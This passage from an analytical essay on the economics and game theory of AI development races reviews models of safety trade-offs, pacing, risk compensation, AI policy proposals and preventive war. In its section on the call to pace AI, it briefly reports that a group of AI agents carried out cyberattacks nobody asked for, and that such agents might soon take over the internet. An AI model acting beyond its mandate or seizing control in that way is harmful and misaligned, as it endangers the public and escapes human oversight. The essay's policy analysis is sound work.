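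Suppose the follower is one level behind. Each time it deploys the only version it can build, it has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise nothing happens. The leader can deploy an equally powerful version with a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of disaster. It could also deploy a stronger version, with a 14 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of disaster, but that isn't worth the extra risk. Each state has a 1 percent chance per period of moving up a level.

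If the enmity is 0.5, the follower waits, and the race has about a 7 percent chance of ending in disaster. If the enmity is 0.9, the follower gambles, and the chance of disaster is 41 percent. If the follower then catches up before anything happens, the chance falls back to 7 percent, because the follower can now use the version it understands.

Stafford and colleagues find that a close race is safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the follower's technology is good enough to give it a real chance. When enmity is moderate or the follower is too weak, the follower deploys nothing unless it catches up, and a close race is more dangerous. The leader may also take more risk to end the race before a reckless follower causes a disaster. Higher enmity never makes the race safer in this model.

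The effect of a milder trade-off is less predictable. Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger, because states then use versions that they had considered too risky. This is *risk compensation*. The values in one of their charts, applied to two states that are level, give an example. The enmity is 0.3, and each state can choose between two versions:

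| | Wins | Causes a disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker version | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Stronger version | 70% | 25% | 5% |

Each state will use the weaker version if it expects the other to do the same, and the chance that the race ends in disaster is then 9 percent. If engineers reduce the stronger version's chance of disaster from 25 to 20 percent, each state would rather use the stronger version, and the overall chance of disaster rises from 9 to 21 percent. The improvement makes the race safer than before only if it brings the stronger version's risk below about 8 percent.

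Bitter rivals are more likely to be using the strongest version already, in which case any improvement in its safety helps. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it removes most of the danger. This advice assumes that the rivals were cautious beforehand, which is the best case. Two states will both use the strongest version if each expects the other to, even when it has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster. Withholding a safety improvement would then make things worse.

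### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the model for two states but let luck affect the result. If a state's performance, c − s, exceeds its rival's by d, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−m·d)),

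where m is the *decisiveness* of the race, meaning how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88 percent chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues analysed.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because reducing safety improves a state's chances of winning more. The calculation is simplest for two equally capable states that know they are equal. Reducing safety by a small amount raises a state's chance of winning by m/4 times that amount, and winning instead of losing is worth e·s. But in the half of cases where the state would have won anyway, it is now more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the added risk balance when safety is s = 2/(e·m).

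The next table compares such a pair with two states that know one of them is ahead by a full unit of capability, as much as a state could gain by abandoning every precaution. The enmity is 0.9:

| Decisiveness m | Chance of disaster, equal states | Chance of disaster, one state far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 9% |
| 5 | 56% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 9% |

Learning about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they discover that they are far apart, since the leader can be careful without losing its lead, but they neglect safety to win when they discover that they are close. The danger from close rivals grows quickly with decisiveness, while the danger from distant ones hardly changes.

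States that know only their own capability respond less to decisiveness. Most of the danger then comes from weak states, which take risks because they can expect to win only if the rival is weak too, and which become more careful only slowly as decisiveness falls. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer at low and moderate decisiveness, while private information is safer at high decisiveness. In their main example, the switch happens when decisiveness, m, is about 6, at which a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 77 percent chance of winning. States that don't know even their own capability never take more risk than states that know only their own.

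This qualifies the earlier finding that information is dangerous, which came from a model without luck. Fudenberg and Koh show that openness also helps when rivals can respond to each other over time, because hidden progress makes it harder for them to keep to a slow pace.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the eventual loser runs dangerous tests along the way. Each state's care then partly benefits its rival, so each takes less care. If the winner's and loser's precautions matter equally, the enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses a safety level 45 percent lower than it would if only the winner's precautions mattered (unless it would have chosen complete safety in that case).

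Their main historical example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and spending rose steeply. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 although some scientists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be very unlikely.

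The timing fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which raised its stake in beating Germany. Because both changes happened at about the same time, the case can't show how much of the greater risk-taking came from decisiveness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of information with the imaginary missile gap of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping to discourage the United States, which instead built more of its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented the race. That seems plausible, but the example concerns how many missiles each side built, and is little evidence of whether either took fewer precautions in building them.

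### Why three laboratories hurry

In the example at the start of this section, a state had two reasons to hurry: hurrying improved its position, and its rival bore half of the damage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Li Gan, measures these two incentives separately for three AI companies during a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. Each company decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. If it goes more slowly, safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives.

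Racing companies spend half of their compute on capability research and finish the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. A common rule that maximised the three companies' combined payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. The companies would then spend only 0.06 percent of their compute on capability research. They would still finish because compute doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold over the 69 months.

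A one-month delay lowers a racing company's expected payoff by 2.75 percent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this, and a lower chance of winning the prize for commercial leadership accounts for the other 2.5. The company counts only a third of the reduction in danger, because the rest benefits its two rivals. Gan calls the part it ignores the *hazard externality*. The delay is therefore worthwhile to the company only if it reduces the total hazard by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points.

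Under a common rule, the companies' relative positions don't change and they count all of the danger, so a month's delay has to reduce the hazard by only 0.25 points. The other two rows of this table each remove one of the reasons for hurrying:

| | Reduction in hazard needed to justify a month's delay | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 points | 18 months | 75% |
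| No contest for the prize | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 points | 55 months | 12% |
| No hazard externality | 1 × 2.75 = 2.75 points | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 points | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, or 91 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it by 42 points, and removing the contest afterwards lowers it by another 27, or 39 percent of the difference. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger will accept three times as much risk for any private gain, including a better chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the difference.

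That figure depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest explains 69 percent of the difference when removed first, 20 percent when removed second and 44 percent on average. If the chance is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality make the companies spend more than half of their compute on capability research even without a contest. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend exactly half of their compute on it. The decomposition therefore explains a speed that he assumed, and it doesn't measure how much real companies care about winning.

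If every company published its capability research immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, because nobody could get ahead and there would be no contest. Publication would also remove the hazard externality. When three companies share their research, one company's contribution speeds up all of them, but only by a third as much as if all three had made the same effort. That company gets a third of the benefit of arriving earlier and bears a third of the added danger, so it weighs the two as the group would.

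Sharing information about capabilities thus has a different effect from sharing the capabilities themselves. A company that learns that its rival is close behind may cut corners, but a company that shares everything it discovers has no lead to defend. Gan acknowledges that real publication is slower and less complete than this. It also reaches foreign competitors. If American companies published everything and Chinese companies did not, the American companies would stop racing each other, but the contest between the two countries would remain.

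### The White House Accord

The accord that President Trump announced on 29 September 2026 is formally called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. The accord asks each company for four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
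- an internal team that checks that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord sets no penalties, although its text says that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supported building data centres rapidly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving companies to police themselves.

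Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it puts no limit on speed and each company still gains as much from hurrying. It could reduce the danger, though, by making companies do more safety work. If all three companies in his model raised the share of compute they spend on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4 percent.

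Risk compensation cancels part of the benefit of more productive safety research. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. But the companies would respond by spending 61 percent of their compute on capability research, up from 50 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent.

Gan's verdict may be too harsh in one respect. His economic model has no auditors or boards, so it ignores the possibility that a committee might hold back an AI model after a bad audit result, which would slow that company down. How often this happens will depend on how much a company loses by delaying, and the accord does nothing to reduce that loss. The accord also doesn't bind Chinese companies, so an American firm that delays a model for safety could still fall behind a foreign rival.

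### More racers, more danger?

Gan finds that the danger grows with the number of companies. When there are two, they spend 11 percent of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. That chance rises to 75 percent with three companies and 81 percent with four. Each additional company is one more rival to take the prize from, and it lowers the share of the danger that each company takes into account. These figures assume that, at a given speed, more companies create no more total danger. If each new company adds its own danger instead, the companies may race less hard as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

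*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes toward speed. This describes what might happen if a government broke up an AI company. In Gan's model, each new company brings its own compute, which is closer to a foreign rival arriving with its own data centres.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Suppose safe AGI is worth 50 to the firm that builds it, a disaster lowers every firm's payoff by 100, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent whoever wins. The winner expects 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10, and a loser expects −40. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that can't stop the others would rather win than lose, since a disaster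 would harm it either way.

*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about this research, connects the result with AI executives who warn of catastrophe while investing billions. These executives may sincerely want rules that bind everyone, because a common limit would spare them from having to keep up with rivals.

The critical number of firms also affects whether restricting compute is a good idea. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are only a few firms, more resources also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster, but when there are many, they make it more dangerous. A government that merges its national laboratories might therefore reduce the risk further by giving them more compute, while giving more compute to a crowded industry would increase it. But two rival countries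 that each had a single well-funded laboratory would still be racing each other.

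## Whether rivals race or hold back

A state does better by racing only if the advantage it gains outweighs the danger its own racing adds, and this can change with what its rival does. Opponents of slowing AI down often argue that each side must race because the other will, but that is true only in some games.

### Three games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for RAND, models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and racing at the expense of safety. One country gets AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the other's chance falls to x. Racing by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

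Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20 percent. Racing raises a country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, whatever the rival does. The stake is 60, so racing is worth 18 before counting the danger. If c is 10, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma* (the first number in each cell is State 1's payoff):

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 70, 70 | 42, 78 |
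| State 1 races | 78, 42 | 60, 60 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 60, although each would get 70 if both held back. The usual argument is too weak for this game, because each state would race even if it knew the other would not.

If c is 30, the game becomes a *stag hunt*. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone.

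| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 70, 70 | 22, 58 |
| State 1 races | 58, 22 | 40, 40 |

It is now an equilibrium for both states to race, and also for both to hold back. Each state should do what it expects its rival to do. In this example, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 18/c, or 60 percent. If c were 90, the threshold would be 20 percent.

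Abraham and colleagues assume that one racing country creates all of the danger and that a second adds none. They acknowledge that the game would change if the second added more. Suppose the first country to race costs both of them 10, and the second costs both a further 30. The result is *chicken*, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses:

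| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 70, 70 | 42, 78 |
| State 1 races | 78, 42 | 30, 30 |

In chicken, a state that is sure its rival will race should hold back, because it gets 42 by holding back and only 30 by racing. This is the opposite of the usual argument, that a state should race if its rival will. But each state would rather be the only one racing, so a government can gain by convincing its rival that it will race whatever the rival does. If both governments try this, both may end up racing and getting 30.

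Racing is worth 18 in all three games, so the danger that each racer adds determines which game the states are playing:

| Danger added by the first racer | Danger added by the second racer | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 18 | Below 18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 18 | Below 18 | Stag hunt |
| Below 18 | Above 18 | Chicken |
| Above 18 | Above 18 | Both hold back regardless |

A smaller stake has the same effect as a greater danger. If the loser could copy enough to get 70 instead of 40, racing would be worth only 9, and a danger of 10 would be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

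Trust that a rival will hold back can't prevent a race in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can in the stag hunt. In chicken, such trust encourages racing, because a state does better by racing if it is more than 60 percent sure its rival will hold back.

The two states may also disagree about the danger. If one believes that c is 30 and the other believes it is 10, the less worried state races whatever the other does. If the more worried state understands this, it races too. Convincing only one government of the danger would change nothing, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise a shared assessment of the risk.

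### When the rival can respond

Countries can change their pace during a race, so Abraham and colleagues also divide it into rounds. AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and its arrival ends the game. A round can represent the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and respond.

Suppose both countries hold back in the prisoner's dilemma above, but each will race permanently if the other ever does. A country that races first gains its extra 18 only if AGI arrives before the rival responds, but it loses 10 from the added danger no matter when AGI arrives. Racing first therefore benefits it only if the chance of AGI arriving within the round is above 10/18, or 56 percent. Two countries that would certainly race in a single round can both hold back if they respond to each other quickly enough.

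This calculation ignores what countries earn before AGI arrives. Restraint is easier if careful development is more profitable in the meantime, and harder if faster development wins customers, as it seems to in today's AI market. Restraint also fails if the countries know which round will be the last. Both would race in that round, so neither could reward restraint in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both race from the start, a result known as backward induction.

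### When each state would choose a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* extends the comparison to unequal rivals and calculates how bad a disaster would have to be for each to want a moratorium on superintelligence. It assumes that a state has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI if it wins after racing, and no chance if it wins after pausing. As before, a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W. If the winner loses control, both states get −C.

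If both states choose the same pace, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures how much luck matters. Racing while the rival pauses adds 0.15 to a state's relative capability. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both choose the same pace. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15)·(1 − exp(−0.15/σ))·q − 1,

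and prefers to pause even if its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85·W/0.15)·(exp(0.15/σ) − 1)·q − 1.

If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, these formulas give the following ranges of C:

| Leader's chance at equal pace | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
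| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

W, the drop from victory to defeat, is set at 1, and C is the further drop from defeat to disaster. When C is zero, a disaster is as bad as defeat. Equal rivals are in a stag hunt when C is between 1.6 and 8.9.

When the leader is far ahead and C is moderate, the leader pauses and the follower races. The outcome resembles the game of chicken, but the follower doesn't need to bluff, because the leader prefers to pause whatever the follower does. The follower races because it would probably lose if both moved at the same pace, so it has less to protect. At a higher C, the follower pauses too.

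A smaller prize for the winner makes restraint easier. If W falls to 0.7, equal rivals can both pause once C exceeds 0.8 instead of 1.6, and are certain to do so above 5.9 instead of 8.9. Restraint is also easier when luck plays a larger role. If W is 1 and σ is 0.2, these thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2.

In the paper's formulas, σ measures how indecisive the race is. The paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but one of the two states always wins in the formulas. The calculations therefore show that a less decisive race favours a pause, but not that doubts about superintelligence would.

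The "moratorium" is also milder than a real ban, because states that both pause still build superintelligence, with perfect safety and no loss from the delay. A real ban would postpone or give up the benefits, so both states would want one only if a disaster were worse than these thresholds.

The paper argues that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing surveys, open letters and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. In one poll, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. This evidence is about public opinion, mostly in the United States, and doesn't show what value of C the American or Chinese government would act on.

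### Why uncertainty doesn't make rivals wait

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* sets out the full version of Tan's preemption game. It explains why rival states speed up, where an ordinary investor would wait, by what happens to the side that waits. Two states can each deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. It works with probability π and otherwise does damage of D to both. If the winner takes everything, the state that deploys first expects

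πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other expects −(1 − π)D. The expected damage appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

Suppose I is 10, π is 80 percent and D is 500. Going first is better than going second once V exceeds 12.5, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only once V exceeds 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the *suicide region*, where each state rushes to deploy an AGI that it expects to leave it worse off. If V is 100, the first to deploy expects −30 and the other expects −100. Doubling D to 1,000 leaves the lower threshold at 12.5 and raises the upper one to 262.5, so a greater danger widens the region.

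Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that refrains from attacking can expect to survive if its rival refrains too. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if V exceeded 137.5, and this threshold would rise with D.

The difference comes from an assumption about the rival. Tan's follower suffers the expected damage because the other state deploys anyway. If both can wait, the choice at V = 100 looks like this for each state:

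| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −100 |
| Deploy | −30 | −65 |

(If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of going first.)

This is a stag hunt, so it is an equilibrium for both states to wait, even inside the suicide region. The size of the disaster, D, also matters again. When D is 500, a state should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 54 percent likely to wait. When D is 1,000, the threshold falls to 21 percent. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable accident, would not slow the race unless it changed the rewards for winning. That is right if each state is certain that the other will deploy. If they are unsure, an accident that convinces both of the danger could persuade them to wait.

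Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues study the choice of whether to race before a race begins, whereas his model starts with the race under way. But a race can still stop after it has started, so it is better to treat the rival's speed as an open question than as a given.

However, a greater danger can speed up the race when each state thinks it is more careful than its rival, even though they can't both be right. If a state thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, going first reduces its expected damage by a tenth of D. If D is 500, that reduction is worth 50, enough to make the state prefer going first even if AGI had no other value. Tan calls this benefit the *saviour premium*.

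Tan's remedies change the payoffs. A developer could post a deposit that it would forfeit for deploying an uncertified system. The deposit would have to be twice D to make developers as cautious as the two states would jointly want, and Tan admits nobody could pay that much. Sharing the prize would also work, but in the example the follower would need about 48 percent of it.

### Releasing a model too early

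Competition over timing can make firms rush even when they ignore the danger. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) models two firms whose AI improves with development time. The first to release gets 70 percent of the market and the other gets 30 percent. In Qi's main example, the discount rate is 10 percent and quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t) times its maximum.

A firm without competitors would release after 2.40 years, at 91 percent of maximum quality. If it also counted the harm that a poor system does to others, it would release only slightly later, after 2.64 years. With two firms, the threat of being second brings the release forward to 0.38 years, when quality is 32 percent of the maximum. In this example, firms therefore rush mainly to preempt a rival, and only slightly because they ignore the harm to others.

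Qi has both firms release at 0.38 years, but the payoffs don't support this. A firm earns 0.15 if it releases when its rival does, but 0.21 if it lets the rival go first and waits until 2.40 years. The example therefore supports one firm releasing prematurely and the other releasing much later.

Both firms would gain by waiting until 2.40 years, when each would earn 0.36. But a firm that released just before its rival would earn 0.50, so a mere promise to wait has no effect. A promise can work if others can detect and punish a breach. Qi cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause if safety measures lagged behind capabilities. The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing.

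Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period before release would backfire, because firms would submit unfinished models earlier to keep their place in the race. This doesn't follow from the economic model. An equal delay for all firms reduces the value of being first and of being second by the same proportion, so firms would still submit at 0.38 years and release later. A minimum quality standard would be more useful, since it would make firms improve their models before release.

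### When firms pace themselves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two firms that care only about profit can slow down without an agreement. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast its capability grows, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a steady rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face the risk of a single disaster that would end all their profits.

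A firm with capability A₁, whose rival has capability A₂, makes a yearly profit of exp(αA₁ − βA₂). The firm's own progress raises this profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance at the same pace. Development costs nothing in the model, so the only reason to slow down is the danger.

Suppose the discount rate is 0.10 and g is 0.5, and profits grow by 0.05 a year when both firms race (α − β = 0.05). The firms start level at the safety threshold, each earning 1 a year. If both *pace*, advancing as fast as the threshold, their profits grow by 0.025 a year and each firm is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.025) = 13.3. If both race under a constant hazard λ, each is worth 1/(0.10 + λ − 0.05). The pair is therefore better off pacing than racing if λ exceeds 0.025.

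This is a joint comparison between two paths that the firms follow together. It doesn't show that either firm would slow down by itself, which depends on how its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for equilibria in which firms react only to their current positions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
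- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and a strategy of always racing is not.

If α is 0.08 and β is 0.03, the cutoffs are 0.025 and 0.04:

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 13.3 | Racing |
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 13.3 | Either |
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 13.3 | Pacing |

(When the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, the cutoffs apply to an average that Fudenberg and Koh call the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard under which racing would be worth the same.)

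The lower cutoff is the same as in the joint comparison because firms see each other's progress at once. If one firm speeds up and the other immediately does too, neither gains a lead, and both move from pacing to racing. A firm will therefore speed up only if joint racing is worth more to it than joint pacing.

The upper cutoff comes from a firm that is ahead of a rival that always races. This leader can stay at the safety threshold until the rival catches up, whereas a firm level with the rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival keeps pushing the frontier forward. When g is 0.5, a lead equal to one year of racing gives the leader two years without danger. By slowing down, it avoids a total hazard of 2λ but gives up one unit of capability, which lowers its later profits by about 8 percent. Slowing down is worthwhile if 2λ is more than 0.08, so the cutoff for λ is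 0.04.

The middle region, where both firms would rather pace but might race anyway, covers a range of hazards of width (1 − g)β. It would disappear if one firm's progress did not hurt the other. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms then give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If g were 0.8, the cutoffs would be 0.01 and 0.016.

Even above the upper cutoff, firms that are far past the threshold may keep racing. Their existing technology stays dangerous during a pause, so they would give up growth and still not be safe for years. At a hazard of 0.05, two evenly matched firms wait for safety only if it will catch up within about 4.6 years; at 0.03, the limit is about 1.2 years. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, rivals can lose the chance to pace by starting too late.

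### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh point out that a delay between developing a capability and deploying it lets a firm race undetected while its rival holds back. If the delay is two years and g is 0.5, the firm gains a lead equal to one year of racing, which its rival can't close.

In the example, at a hazard of 0.03, firms can sustain pacing if the delay is no longer than about 5.2 years. At a hazard of 0.026, just above the point where pacing becomes better for the pair, the limit is 0.9 years. These limits depend on the example's modest growth rates. If every rate were ten times as high, the limits would be a tenth as long, or about six months and one month.

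When the danger is above the upper cutoff, firms can keep pacing however long it takes to detect racing, because racing isn't worth the danger even when nobody notices it. But with a delay in detection, mutual racing also remains an equilibrium at every level of danger. A firm that is level with a racing rival only loses profit by slowing down, since the rival's progress makes the world just as dangerous. Secrecy can therefore lead firms to abandon restraint when the danger is moderate, and even severe danger doesn't guarantee restraint.

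Fudenberg and Koh model companies and say only that their results might also apply to AI competition between the United States and China. States probably care more about relative position than companies do, which would bring β closer to α. The lower cutoff would then fall towards zero while the upper one stayed at (1 − g)α. For most levels of danger, both states would prefer to pace, but each would race if it expected the other to. Their beliefs about each other would therefore matter even more than they do for companies.

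### The call to pace AI

By the autumn of 2026, most American AI leaders publicly favoured slowing down. On 4 September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter asking all frontier laboratories to negotiate a common pacing framework that outsiders could verify. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support.

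Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two main reasons for pacing AI development: AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies, but made no such commitment to a slower pace.

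That choice fits the theory well. In a stag hunt, or in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, slowing down unilaterally achieves little, but letting rivals see one's progress makes it easier for everyone to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators as a way for rivals to learn about hidden capabilities sooner. The evaluators would have to report progress as well as safety problems, and rivals would have to trust them.

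Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous AI models from the weak ones of that time. In the model, this means g was close to zero. With g at zero, pacing would have meant standing still, and the cutoffs in the example would have been 0.05 and 0.08, twice as high as with g at 0.5. His argument for pacing today depends on safety researchers making good use of the extra time.

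Self-improving AI, which worries Amodei, could make restraint either less or more likely. If the fastest possible speed of development doubled while safety advanced as before, the cutoffs in the example would triple, to 0.075 and 0.12, because racing would bring much faster growth. Self-improvement would make restraint more likely only if it raised the danger by more than it raised the cutoffs. Amodei evidently believes that it does, since he expects that within 6 to 12 months such a group of agents could be able to take over the entire internet.

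One objection to holding back is that a rival will press ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. This is a good argument against stopping alone if the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. It is much weaker against a verified limit on both sides, unless the race is a prisoner's dilemma and neither side can respond to cheating in time.

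Another objection concerns who sets the pace. Karpf agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A rule isn't harmful just because the leader has an interest in it, but that interest is a good reason to let someone else write the rule.

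In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes partway towards this by proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and would limit both full self-improvement and the overall pace. He still rejects a general halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, the reasoning behind Tan's saviour premium.

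Amodei promises that pacing need not take away companies' commercial advantage or the United States' lead, which is the hardest part of his proposal to reconcile with the theory. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a follower races until it has caught up, and a leader that chooses restraint waits for it. American law could hold American companies to a common pace without changing their order, but it can't hold China to that pace. Amodei wants to work with China on safety while keeping export controls that hold it back. If China is still behind, it would need some other reason to slow down, such as a share of the benefits or fear of an accident.

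## Breakout, detection and preventive attack

A state that expects its rival to become much stronger may do better by attacking now, before anyone has won the race, even if both would prefer a peaceful settlement. An agreement to slow down doesn't remove this danger, because each side must then worry about *breakout*, in which the other abandons the agreed limit, secretly or openly, to gain a lead before anyone can respond.

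### Why a coming shift can cause a war

War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful division should usually leave each of them better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave essentially two reasons why rational states might still fail to agree on one. States may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. This *commitment problem* causes *preventive wars*, which states start to keep a rival from growing stronger.

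Suppose two states divide a stake of 1 every year, and a war would settle the division for good. The declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war today. Losses from the war would reduce its payoff by 0.1 a year, so attacking now is worth 0.5 a year. From next year, its chance of winning will be 0.3. The rising state makes the offers, and the discount factor is 0.9, so each year counts for nine-tenths as much as the year before.

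The most that the rising state can offer this year is the whole stake. From next year it will offer only 0.2, because the declining state could then get no more by fighting. This year has a weight of 0.1 in the average and all later years together have a weight of 0.9, so the best peaceful offer is worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

The declining state therefore attacks. The rising state would promise it 0.5 every year to avoid the war. But once the rising state is stronger, it will have no reason to keep that promise, and no court can enforce it.

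If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.55, peace would be worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505 to that state, and peace would hold. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the chance fell from 0.6 to 0.3 in six yearly steps of 0.05, the rising state could compensate its rival for each step, and there would be no war.

Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. Advanced chips are an example of the last, because a state that gives them up also weakens its position in the next negotiation.

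### Attacking on suspicion

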